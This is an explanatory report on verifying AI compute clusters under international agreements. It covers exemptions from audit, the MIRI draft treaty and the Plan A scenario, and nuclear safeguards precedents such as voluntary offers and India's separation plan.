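# Verifying AI compute clusters: existing capacity, self-designated sites and exemptions from audit

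## What a verification regime covers and what it can leave out

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Most proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would check the computing hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the reasons. Advanced AI needs very large amounts of computing power. The machines are physical, so inspectors can find and count them, and a government can withhold them, unlike an algorithm that anyone can copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

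Agreements to verify AI compute exist only as drafts so far. By the time governments sign one, companies and states will already have millions of AI chips running in their data centers, bought before any such rules applied. The parties will have to decide which of those chips inspectors may see.

### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The usual yardstick is the H100, from the US company Nvidia. It performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition. At that speed, one H100 performs about 8.6×10^19 FLOP in a day.

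Analysts measure training runs in total FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s running at peak speed would take 58 days to do that much computation. Real runs reach only part of the peak. At 40 percent, for example, the same run would take almost five months.

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 that gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, so a chip with a TPP of 31,680 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing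 the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses H100-equivalents to add up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes. The biggest clusters are far larger. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

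Clusters are mainly used for training, which creates or changes a model, and inference, which runs a finished model, for instance to answer users. The same chips can do both. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used them for research, training and serving around a billion users. An operator switches a cluster between training and inference by loading different software, and the building looks the same afterwards.

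### The steps of verification

An agreement first has to define which chips count, how many of them make a cluster worth inspecting, and what the owners may not do with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for several months. It argues that below that scale, inspectors would have to intrude on ordinary computers, and small violations would be hard to distinguish from noise using random samples. Any such threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

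Next, owners or governments declare the chips they have. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and of the connections between them. Baker and colleagues would add a declaration of the models, data and code that ran on the chips. Even the register is hard to fill for existing chips. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions in circulation, only public estimates.

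Inspectors then check the declaration. In the simplest version, they visit the site, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and leave cameras to show whether any chip is moved. Random sampling works well when many chips are missing. If a site lists 5,000 chips and 500 are missing, a random check of 30 has about a 96% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

The fourth step is to monitor use, because a chip's location does not reveal what it computes. One method is to account for chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 5,000 chips supply 3.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator's declared workloads explain 3.4 million of them, and the inspectors confirm this by rerunning parts of those workloads. On H100s, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours could have produced at most about 7×10^23 FLOP, which the inspectors can compare with the size of run that the agreement forbids.

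The last step is to search for undeclared compute, using satellite images, electricity records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need this search only when they enter the agreement, because no new chips can reach hidden sites later. The search would then mainly look for chips made before the agreement. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings, partly because fewer than 20 plants fabricate advanced chips.

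A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a company lists 10,000 chips at one site and has exactly 10,000 there, its declaration is correct. If it also has 5,000 undeclared chips in a second building, the declaration is still correct but incomplete. The terms come from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out in 1993 to get better at checking completeness.

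According to Baker and colleagues, completeness in computing requires that there be no unknown clusters and that known clusters do no unreported work. Finding every chip in a country would address only the first requirement.

Baker and colleagues also give the rule that a whole regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch nine violations in ten at the sites they visit and one in ten at the sites they do not, a violator will use the unvisited sites and face a one in ten chance of being caught. A few closed sites can therefore matter more than a large number of open ones. The rule is approximate, because moving a project to an unvisited site may be expensive, and a violator could instead commit violations in several places, each too small to notice.

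### Five ways to fall outside inspection

An agreement can exempt sites from inspection based on date, size, declared purpose, ownership, or military status. Sites can also escape inspection through concealment, which violates the agreement.

A US export rule that the Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026 contains small examples of all four lawful kinds, although it concerns licences and involves no inspections. One is exemption by date, or grandfathering. Shipments already on their way may proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Another is exemption by size. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100s, to companies from China and other restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department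 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The exemption by purpose covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The exemption by owner applies in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, where shipments need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. In a treaty, the most likely exemption by owner would cover military sites.

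Concealment differs from all of these because the owner was required to declare the site and did not. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls concealed sites "dark compute" and examines the sea floor as one possible hiding place.

A site that is exempt from audit can still be required to declare its chips, listing them on the register by serial number. According to Katten, the US-headquartered companies that need no licence in those five countries must still report every month, so the government knows about chips whose export it did not review. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, many states must tell the IAEA the quantity, use and location of some of the material that it has exempted.

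Under all four lawful exemptions, someone must decide whether a site qualifies, and in self-designation the inspected party does. An owner could state when it installed its chips, or where one cluster ends and the next begins. An operator could state the purpose of a workload, and a government could label a building military. Every regime starts from what the parties report about themselves, but in self-designation that report also determines whether the site is exempt. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

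Some of the four labels are easier to check than others. Sales records can confirm a date, and a count can confirm a size, provided the rule adds up sites that work together, as the US rule does for linked data centers. A declared purpose can stop being true at any time. The US rule also covers this, at least on paper. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can come under the licence requirement if their use changes. Military status is the hardest to check because it keeps out the inspectors who could verify it.

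### An accounting identity

Every chip falls into one of three groups, which gives a simple sum:

**total capacity = audited + declared but exempt + undeclared**

"Undeclared" here means everything missing from the register, including hidden clusters and chips that the agreement never required anyone to declare, such as those in clusters below the size limit.

A hypothetical state has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which 700,000 are open to audit, 200,000 are declared but exempt, and 100,000 are undeclared. Inspectors can measure the auditable capacity, but they know the exempt capacity only from the state's own report. They must work out the undeclared capacity by subtracting the other two from an outside estimate of the total, so a small percentage error in the total becomes a much larger one in the undeclared amount. If an estimate of 1,000,000 could be wrong by 10 percent in either direction,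 the undeclared capacity could be anywhere from zero to 200,000.

Outside estimates vary by more than that, depending on what they count. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation, assuming chips take three months to go into service. The larger figure is safer for verification, because an owner can install an uninstalled chip anywhere.

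The middle term deserves as much attention as the last because the 200,000 exempt H100-equivalents in this example could, at peak speed, do about 5×10^26 FLOP in a month, as much as the Grok 4 training run. A complete register would show that those chips exist, but not what they were used for.

### Why negotiators grant exemptions

Inspections require money and staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centers as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The burden grows quickly as the size threshold for inspection falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (enough for about 100). Most of these buildings hold no AI chips, but someone has to confirm that. Exempting small sites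 avoids most of this work, but Scher and Thiergart note that a state could then split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. They expect such distributed training to become practical and think a state intent on cheating would willingly pay 30 percent more for it.

Objections based on military secrecy are harder to resolve with money. Scher and Thiergart warn that a rule covering every data center above 5 megawatts might include those that run a government's classified networks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that even a site's location or capacity could reveal strategically valuable information. Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosing locations, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If that precedent applies to data centers, secrecy is a better reason to refuse inspections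 than to leave a site off the register.

Companies also have secrets, above all their algorithms and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. How much an inspection exposes depends on the method. Inspectors need a workload's code and data to run it again, but they can monitor a rack of chips by camera without seeing either. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the data connections between groups of chips, so that a cluster could answer users but not join a large training run. This would not require inspectors to see the code. A negotiator worried about trade secrets could therefore ask for a less intrusive method before asking for an exemption. But most of the technical methods in their survey still needed years of development in 2024, and until they are ready, negotiators may have to choose between an intrusive inspection and none.

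The remaining reason is political. An agreement needs the states that host large amounts of computing power, since any of them could misuse it or rent it to someone who will. Some of these states may regard inspection as interference in their domestic affairs and sign only if they get an exemption. Exemptions can also cause resentment among other states. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection, but according to the IAEA they offered up civil facilities, partly to calm fears that inspection would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Whether an exemption is worth granting depends on what happens without it. If the imaginary state above refuses to sign without its exemption, a million chips will go uninspected instead of 200,000 declared ones.

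## What draft AI agreements say about existing chips and exempt sites

Two proposals cover existing chips in enough detail to compare. The first is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt progress, for decades if necessary, towards superintelligence, which MIRI defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The second is Plan A, published in *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. Plan A is a recommendation written as a scenario, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, AI companies continue to make slow progress and publish their research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

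Because the two proposals have different aims, they differ in what they can safely leave out. Under the MIRI draft, nobody may advance, so any unmonitored cluster that could train a dangerous model is a threat, however long the training takes. Supervised companies keep advancing under Plan A, so a hidden cluster is a threat mainly if it can overtake them.

| Question | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
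| Are existing chips included? | Yes, in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, nearly all |
| Who classifies a site? | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | National governments, with inspections that the other side can rely on |
| What is exempt? | Smaller clusters and small training runs | Consumer devices; customer-serving data centers need not publish their work |
| When do the duties start? | For all clusters together, or in stages with the largest sites first | 2029 in the scenario, with nearly full coverage about three years later |

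### Which existing chips come in

The basic unit of the MIRI draft is the covered chip cluster, any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Two standard eight-chip servers in one building are just within the limit, and three exceed it. A second test limits the chips' combined memory to 1,280 gigabytes, to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters.

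The draft prohibits covered clusters outside monitored facilities. According to an annotated version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned, supervised by their own government and the treaty body. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Operators could do non-AI work or run older AI models. Inspectors would check that any chips that are not safe to use stay switched off.

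MIRI wants the chips in known buildings because today's chips have few security features, and it sees no other feasible option short of destroying them. Chips that can report or limit their own use might change this, and MIRI thinks the most relevant estimate for developing them is two to five years. It is optimistic that engineers could refit old chips in one or two years, provided that someone is already tracking them.

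Existing models get a separate and more generous rule. Developers may not train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, less than went into DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B in 2025. Models finished before the agreement enters into force may stay in use, but any further training counts as "post-training" and is limited to 10^23 FLOP. Because the cutoff is the date of entry into force, each year of delay exempts stronger models, and a company that expects the agreement has a reason to finish its largest run first. MIRI accepts the exemption only while existing models are not dangerous to run. It writes that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, an agreement would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

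According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register with their government and submit to inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. A chip that left the factory years before the deal would therefore enter the register through its data center. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is sympathetic to the plan, and says in its *Introducing Plan A* (2026) post that some of his own writing went into it.

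The two available figures for Plan A's coverage differ slightly. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary, reports that the regime would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". Friedman's critical essay, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says the plan seeks declarations and refitted hardware for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the remainder would be about 3 million under the first figure and 2 million under the second.

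### Who decides what a site is

MIRI's draft requires inspectors to monitor any cluster whose chips together exceed the limit and could be configured to train or run AI, even if the owner declares that it only forecasts the weather. The draft disregards a cluster's purpose because MIRI could find no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

The draft creates a technical body whose director can immediately change the limit that defines a covered cluster if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. At first the council has two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could stop the limit from falling from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents, a change MIRI thinks may become necessary.

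The same council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another party finds suspicious. Its proactive decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either government could block one on its own territory, so the two states with the most advanced AI could exempt their own sites. The MIRI draft partly offsets this by supporting each side's own intelligence gathering, including satellite and cyber surveillance, which would help more with large buildings than with small ones.

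The parties depend more on each other's word for smaller sites, which are harder to find. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Foreign intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000. It is unclear whether they can find sites of 1,000, and finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. The treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, far below all of these sizes.

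Each country's own authorities would do most of the searching for clusters of between 16 and roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They can require owners to report clusters, check chip distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centers and open criminal investigations. Inspectors from the treaty body would supervise them. This should work against a company that hides chips from its government, but much less well against a government that hides them itself. MIRI concedes that supervision may not be enough if a state deliberately undermines its own search. For small and medium-sized sites, the draft therefore removes self-designation by companies but keeps a form of it for states.

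More depends on the label under Plan A, because its rules vary with what a data center does. All data centers with AI chips must accept inspection. Those that train AI must also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and it must be possible to prove that they run the code they claim to run. Data centers that serve customers keep their work private, because people do not want their chatbot conversations in a public database. This gives an operator who wants to do secret research a motive to label a cluster as serving customers. A correct label can also become false overnight if the cluster's use changes.

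### What the drafts leave out

The MIRI draft's main exemption is for small clusters, of up to 16 H100s. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training needs approval, in about a week, but would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. An owner who wanted to assemble 100,000 H100s from exempt clusters would need 6,250 of them, and connecting them for a shared task would legally make them one covered cluster. Under an agreement that ignored sites below 5,000 chips, 20 sites would be enough. The MIRI limit therefore makes splitting far more laborious and gives many more people a chance to notice it.

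The size exemption depends on the treaty's restrictions on research into better training methods. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two years to offset the gains. Before long they would be inspecting home computers, which MIRI considers possibly unworkable and certainly wrong, so the draft restricts the research instead. Anyone who rejects those restrictions, as many scientists would, also has to reconsider whether a fixed size exemption is safe.

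The MIRI draft also exempts some activities by purpose. The technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director judges safe, and either member of the council can veto them. An exception may allow a training run above the 10^24 FLOP limit, with the technical body overseeing it. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it may create a presumption of approval. These projects are exempt from a limit but remain open to inspection, so they weaken verification much less than a closed site of the same size would. Inspectors must be able to tell a medical model from a general one while someone is training it.

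Neither proposal exempts military sites outright. The closest provision is *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It, which covers checking how chips are used. The treaty body would vary how it verifies clusters according to how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security. Every cluster stays inside the treaty, but the two criteria can conflict. For example, a military data center that runs AI on classified data calls for close inspection because it runs AI, but also for caution because the data is classified.

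MIRI proposes methods that give inspectors only the information they need, without exposing military secrets or personal data. Until such methods exist, the only options for a government that will not reveal its secrets are a weak check or switching the chips off, and few armed forces would agree to switch them off. A weak check is therefore the likely compromise, but a government would then put any forbidden project in the buildings it had described as most sensitive. The clause needs a minimum level of verification that applies however sensitive a government says a site is.

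Alexander's list of Plan A's rules contains no exception for military data centers either. The plan does assume that secret ones may exist, and it considers how far they would get. One branch of the scenario gives a covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or one in 400 of the world's total. Plan A argues that this is too little computing capacity to keep pace with the supervised companies. The 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents outside audited sites would be four to six times as many, but they would belong to many owners in many countries, and no single project could easily collect them.

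Plan A also exempts phones, laptops and other consumer devices. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably manage that, but not secretly. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice the current level, the plan would either cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. This is one of the few exemptions in these drafts with a stated condition for ending it. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by counting hardware repurposed for AI towards its limit of 16 H100-equivalents, whatever the hardware's original use.

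*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a much larger exemption based on ownership. It would let one multinational project exceed the limit on AI development that binds everyone else. States would have a reason to join because they would share in the project's results. The objection is that a model nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever trains it. MIRI takes this view of AI development in general, arguing that nobody knows how to give advanced AI human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". It mentions a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for ending the halt. The exemption would also make verification harder in one respect, because the project's staff would learn methods they could use at a hidden site in their own country.

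### When the duties begin

An agreement that covers existing chips has to set a deadline for owners to declare them, and the period before that deadline is the best time to hide some. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, governments could locate the large data centers within days or weeks. Moving smaller clusters into monitored facilities would take longer, partly because it might require new buildings.

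The same notes discuss a staged alternative in which every data center above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to come under the treaty in the first 10 days. Those above 10,000 would follow in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This order matches what other countries can check, and it would give intelligence services time to improve their search for smaller sites.

MIRI acknowledges that staging gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Suppose a state has an unreported site with 12,000 H100-equivalents and 40 days until the deadline for sites of that size. If it moves 3,000 of them to another building before then, the original site falls below 10,000 and gets more time, and the 3,000 are somewhere nobody is watching. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring all owners to declare their chips on the first day and staging only the inspections.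 Inspectors who arrived months later could then compare what they found with those declarations, though this would not help with chips the owner never declared.

Exemptions that negotiators intend as a first stage can also last. MIRI cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent. It did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit underground tests until 1974, and the limit was 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

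The MIRI draft also describes a slower kind of staging, in which states would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. They could take the first steps before they are ready to halt anything. A long transition would be dangerous, though, because it would give governments time to build secret AI facilities. MIRI thinks large ones probably do not exist today, but that governments may build them once they see what superintelligence would mean for their security. An early declaration, even a voluntary one, would record existing chips while governments have less to hide.

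Plan A's deal comes in 2029, when the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, roughly ten times as many as companies had sold by the end of 2025. The parties would have to find nearly all of them, and they would need verification equipment that does not exist yet. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the technology needs one or two years of development. Friedman is more pessimistic. He points out that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, but the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

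### Making the deal reversible

Leaving existing chips in use is risky even if inspectors find them all, because a government that abandons the agreement can start a large training run on chips it already has. MIRI admits that this would leave other countries little time to react. If governments instead scrapped both the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI nonetheless chose to keep the chips to preserve the safe use of existing models, and it relies on verification and the will to enforce the rules.

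Plan A is meant to make withdrawal pointless by letting each side disable the other's computing capacity. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The chips would eventually run cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, and cruder switches would be used until that software is ready. New data centers would be built where the rival could reach them without starting a war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy what the other had built since the deal began.

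The deal treats old and new capacity differently. Because it aims to return both countries to the position they were in before it, existing data centers would be exempt from destruction, though open to inspection while the deal lasts. That position is the race the deal was meant to stop, with at least 200 million H100-equivalents in it. The prospect of returning to it matters because, according to Friedman, its proposers put the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. He adds that exposed data centers could make a crisis worse, because a government that fears losing its own may strike first, or destroy the other side's after a false alarm.

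Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's six authors, has suggested a cruder measure, destroying a fraction of the chips instead of monitoring their use. This would protect military and commercial secrets, because inspectors can watch a chip being shredded without learning what it was computing. But the parties would still have to count the chips first to know how many to destroy. The imaginary state in the earlier example has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which 100,000 are undeclared. If it destroys half of its 900,000 declared chips, it keeps 550,000 in total, and the undeclared share of its capacity rises from 10 percent to 18 percent.

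The effect of destroying chips would also be temporary if research continued. Halving the number of chips doubles the time that a given training run takes. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, less than eight months of progress makes up for that. Destroying chips would therefore only delay training by a fixed amount of time, so it could work better as a supplement to monitoring than as a replacement.

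### Only new chips, or only volunteers

Some plans don't try to find the millions of existing chips because doing so is too difficult. Instead, they track only new chips, starting at the factory. Production is growing quickly, so the old stock soon becomes a small part of the total. If total capacity doubled every year, an initial stock of 20 million unmonitored H100-equivalents would make up about 6 percent of it after four years.

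MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Except for any that had broken down, those 20 million H100-equivalents could do as much computation in the fourth year as in the first. If training methods had improved by then, the same chips could train a more capable model.

Which side is right depends on what the agreement is for. Under a halt, legal projects do not advance, so a hidden one could get ahead even if it worked slowly with a shrinking share of all chips. Under Plan A, legal projects grow with the total, so an old stock of fixed size falls further behind them each year. Exempting old chips could therefore be tolerable after some years in an agreement that lets supervised AI advance, but would be much harder to defend in one that stops it. Even where AI is allowed to advance, the exemption is most dangerous at the beginning,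 when old chips are nearly all the chips there are. Plan A does not rely on the argument that old chips will matter less over time, since it tries to register them too.

A second shortcut is to rely on owners to volunteer their chips. MIRI acknowledges that this is politically easier but objects that some owners will refuse and that those who take part will not believe each other. China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding chips, which would give both a reason to keep hidden reserves of their own.

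MIRI thinks technical measures would not fix the voluntary approach. A chip might one day send proof over the internet of what it is computing, but its owner could decline to install the necessary software. To know that an owner has declined, inspectors must know that the chip exists and where it is. MIRI acknowledges that some plans for refitting old chips seem to assume, without saying so, that someone has already found them.

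The argument is convincing against relying on voluntary submission permanently, but less so against starting with it. Intelligence services need not look for chips that owners volunteer, and later inspectors would have something to check even if the first list were honest but incomplete. The parties would have to avoid treating the list as complete, especially when estimating how large a hidden project could be.

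### Whether the parties can trust the baseline

Supporters of Plan A call it "trustless" because each country would know where the other's chips are and neither could break the deal. Friedman disagrees, arguing that the parties must still trust the initial declarations of computing capacity, the rules for classifying sites, the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the bodies that settle disputes. Each must also trust the other not to use inspections for spying. A halt switch stops only the chips that have one, so every later safeguard depends on an accurate first count of chips.

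He also expects politics to make the count difficult. He thinks China's government is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but much less suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military-linked work. The US government, in his view, has stronger legal institutions but less power to command the private owners of data centers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would all have leverage, and he lists exemptions among the things they would bargain for.

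The plan's covert-project analysis partly answers Friedman, although it was not written as a reply. If a hidden project with one four-hundredth of the world's computing capacity is too slow to matter, the baseline only has to be accurate enough to rule out a much larger project. In the plan's scenario, a 1 percent error in a count of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 2 million, four times the size of that hidden project.

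The answer also depends on a small cluster being unable to make up for its size with better methods. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which a hidden project could read. To limit this risk, Plan A would have companies advance mainly by adding chips and hold back improvements in algorithms. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a related concern in reply to another reader's proposal that US and Chinese officials oversee each other's laboratories. If both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, the commenter wrote, each could secretly run it. The unaudited 1 percent would then be enough to run such an algorithm.

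Friedman's point about classification is harder to answer. A research cluster labelled as customer-serving is on the register, so estimates of hidden chips leave it out. In the scenario, about half of the world's computing capacity goes to AI research, which leaves about 100 million H100-equivalents for everything else. If 1 percent of that were really research that operators had mislabelled, secret research would have a million H100-equivalents, twice as many as the covert project has, in buildings that inspectors had already visited. A more accurate count would not help, so the plan depends here on checking what the chips compute.

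Friedman suggests starting with much less. The two governments would notify each other of large data centers, allow limited access to declared civilian clusters and offer concessions that either side can withdraw. Military sites would stay closed, which would avoid an early dispute over them. MIRI's warning about delay applies especially to these sites, because MIRI expects states to start building secret facilities and military sites are the most natural place for them.

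## Nuclear inspection where states chose which sites to open

Friedman's suggested first step, in which inspectors visit some civilian clusters but no military sites, resembles how nuclear inspection already works in eight countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Its other members promise not to make nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check. In the five recognised states, and in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, the government has a large say in which sites inspectors see.

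### Three kinds of agreement

NPT members without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory or under their control. Each state sends the IAEA an initial inventory, which inspectors verify and then keep current through further reports and visits. According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), 174 states had such an agreement that year. A state with an agreement must declare all its civilian reactors, but it can still hide one. Early inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

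Of the 174 states, 129 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The IAEA concludes that all of a country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use only if the country has both agreements and a full evaluation finds nothing suspicious. In 2018 it reached that conclusion for 70 states, and for the other 104 it concluded only that the material they had declared stayed in peaceful use.

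Item-specific agreements cover only the material, facilities and equipment that they list. They usually exist because a foreign supplier of reactors or fuel insisted on inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan have such agreements, which in 2018 covered 13 facilities in India, nine in Pakistan and one in Israel. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the listed items in the three countries remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion about anything else there. Nuclear Engineering International points out that inspectors do not have access to all of these countries' nuclear facilities.

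The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT does not oblige to accept inspection, have voluntary offer agreements.

### How a voluntary offer works

The government writes a list of eligible sites for the IAEA and can leave off whatever it considers military. The US offer, for instance, excludes activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA then selects a few sites from the list and regularly inspects only those. The government may later withdraw material from safeguards under the terms in the agreement.

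The IAEA's report for 2018, a restricted document that later appeared online, gives the figures for each state:

| State | Eligible sites | Selected | Inspected | Inspections | Person-days of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 61 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 123 |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 3 | 39 | 188 |
| United States | 292 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
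| Total | 417 | 11 | 9 | 70 | 397 |

Inspectors visited about 2 percent of the eligible sites. In Iran, which had 21 facilities under safeguards, they spent 989 person-days in the same year, about two and a half times as many as in all five nuclear-weapon states combined. The number of selected sites had stayed at 11 or 12 since 2014. The IAEA still limited its conclusion for 2024 to nuclear material "in selected facilities".

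A small number of sites can hold a lot of material. The IAEA counts material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. The selected sites held 10,917 significant quantities (about 87 tonnes) of plutonium that had been separated from spent fuel or had never been in a reactor. All but two of the 70 inspections took place at three enrichment plants and four storage sites.

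In choosing these sites, the IAEA considers whether another agreement obliges the state to accept inspection, whether inspectors could gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking exports before they leave would save money in the country that receives them. It does not choose them on suspicion of cheating. The five states are allowed to make nuclear weapons anyway, so the IAEA has little reason to look for the place where material is most likely to be diverted.

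The right to withdraw material also weakens what inspectors can conclude. For 2018, the IAEA found that material at the selected sites had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. It added that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had withdrawn nothing from those sites, but gave no such assurance about China. A nuclear-weapon state that wants its material back can report a withdrawal, whereas a state under a comprehensive agreement that wanted material for a weapon would in most cases have to hide what it was doing.

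### India's separation plan

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most suppliers stopped selling it reactors and fuel. In July 2005 the United States and India agreed to end this isolation. India would separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. In return, it could buy foreign reactors and uranium.

In its 2006 separation plan, India named 14 of its 22 conventional power reactors, running or under construction, as civilian. All 14 were to be under safeguards by 2014. Four already were, two at Tarapur and two in Rajasthan. Two more, which Russia was building at Kudankulam, would have come under safeguards in any case. The plan therefore added eight: four in Rajasthan, two at Narora and two at Kakrapar. By India's figures, the share of its conventional nuclear generating capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 percent.

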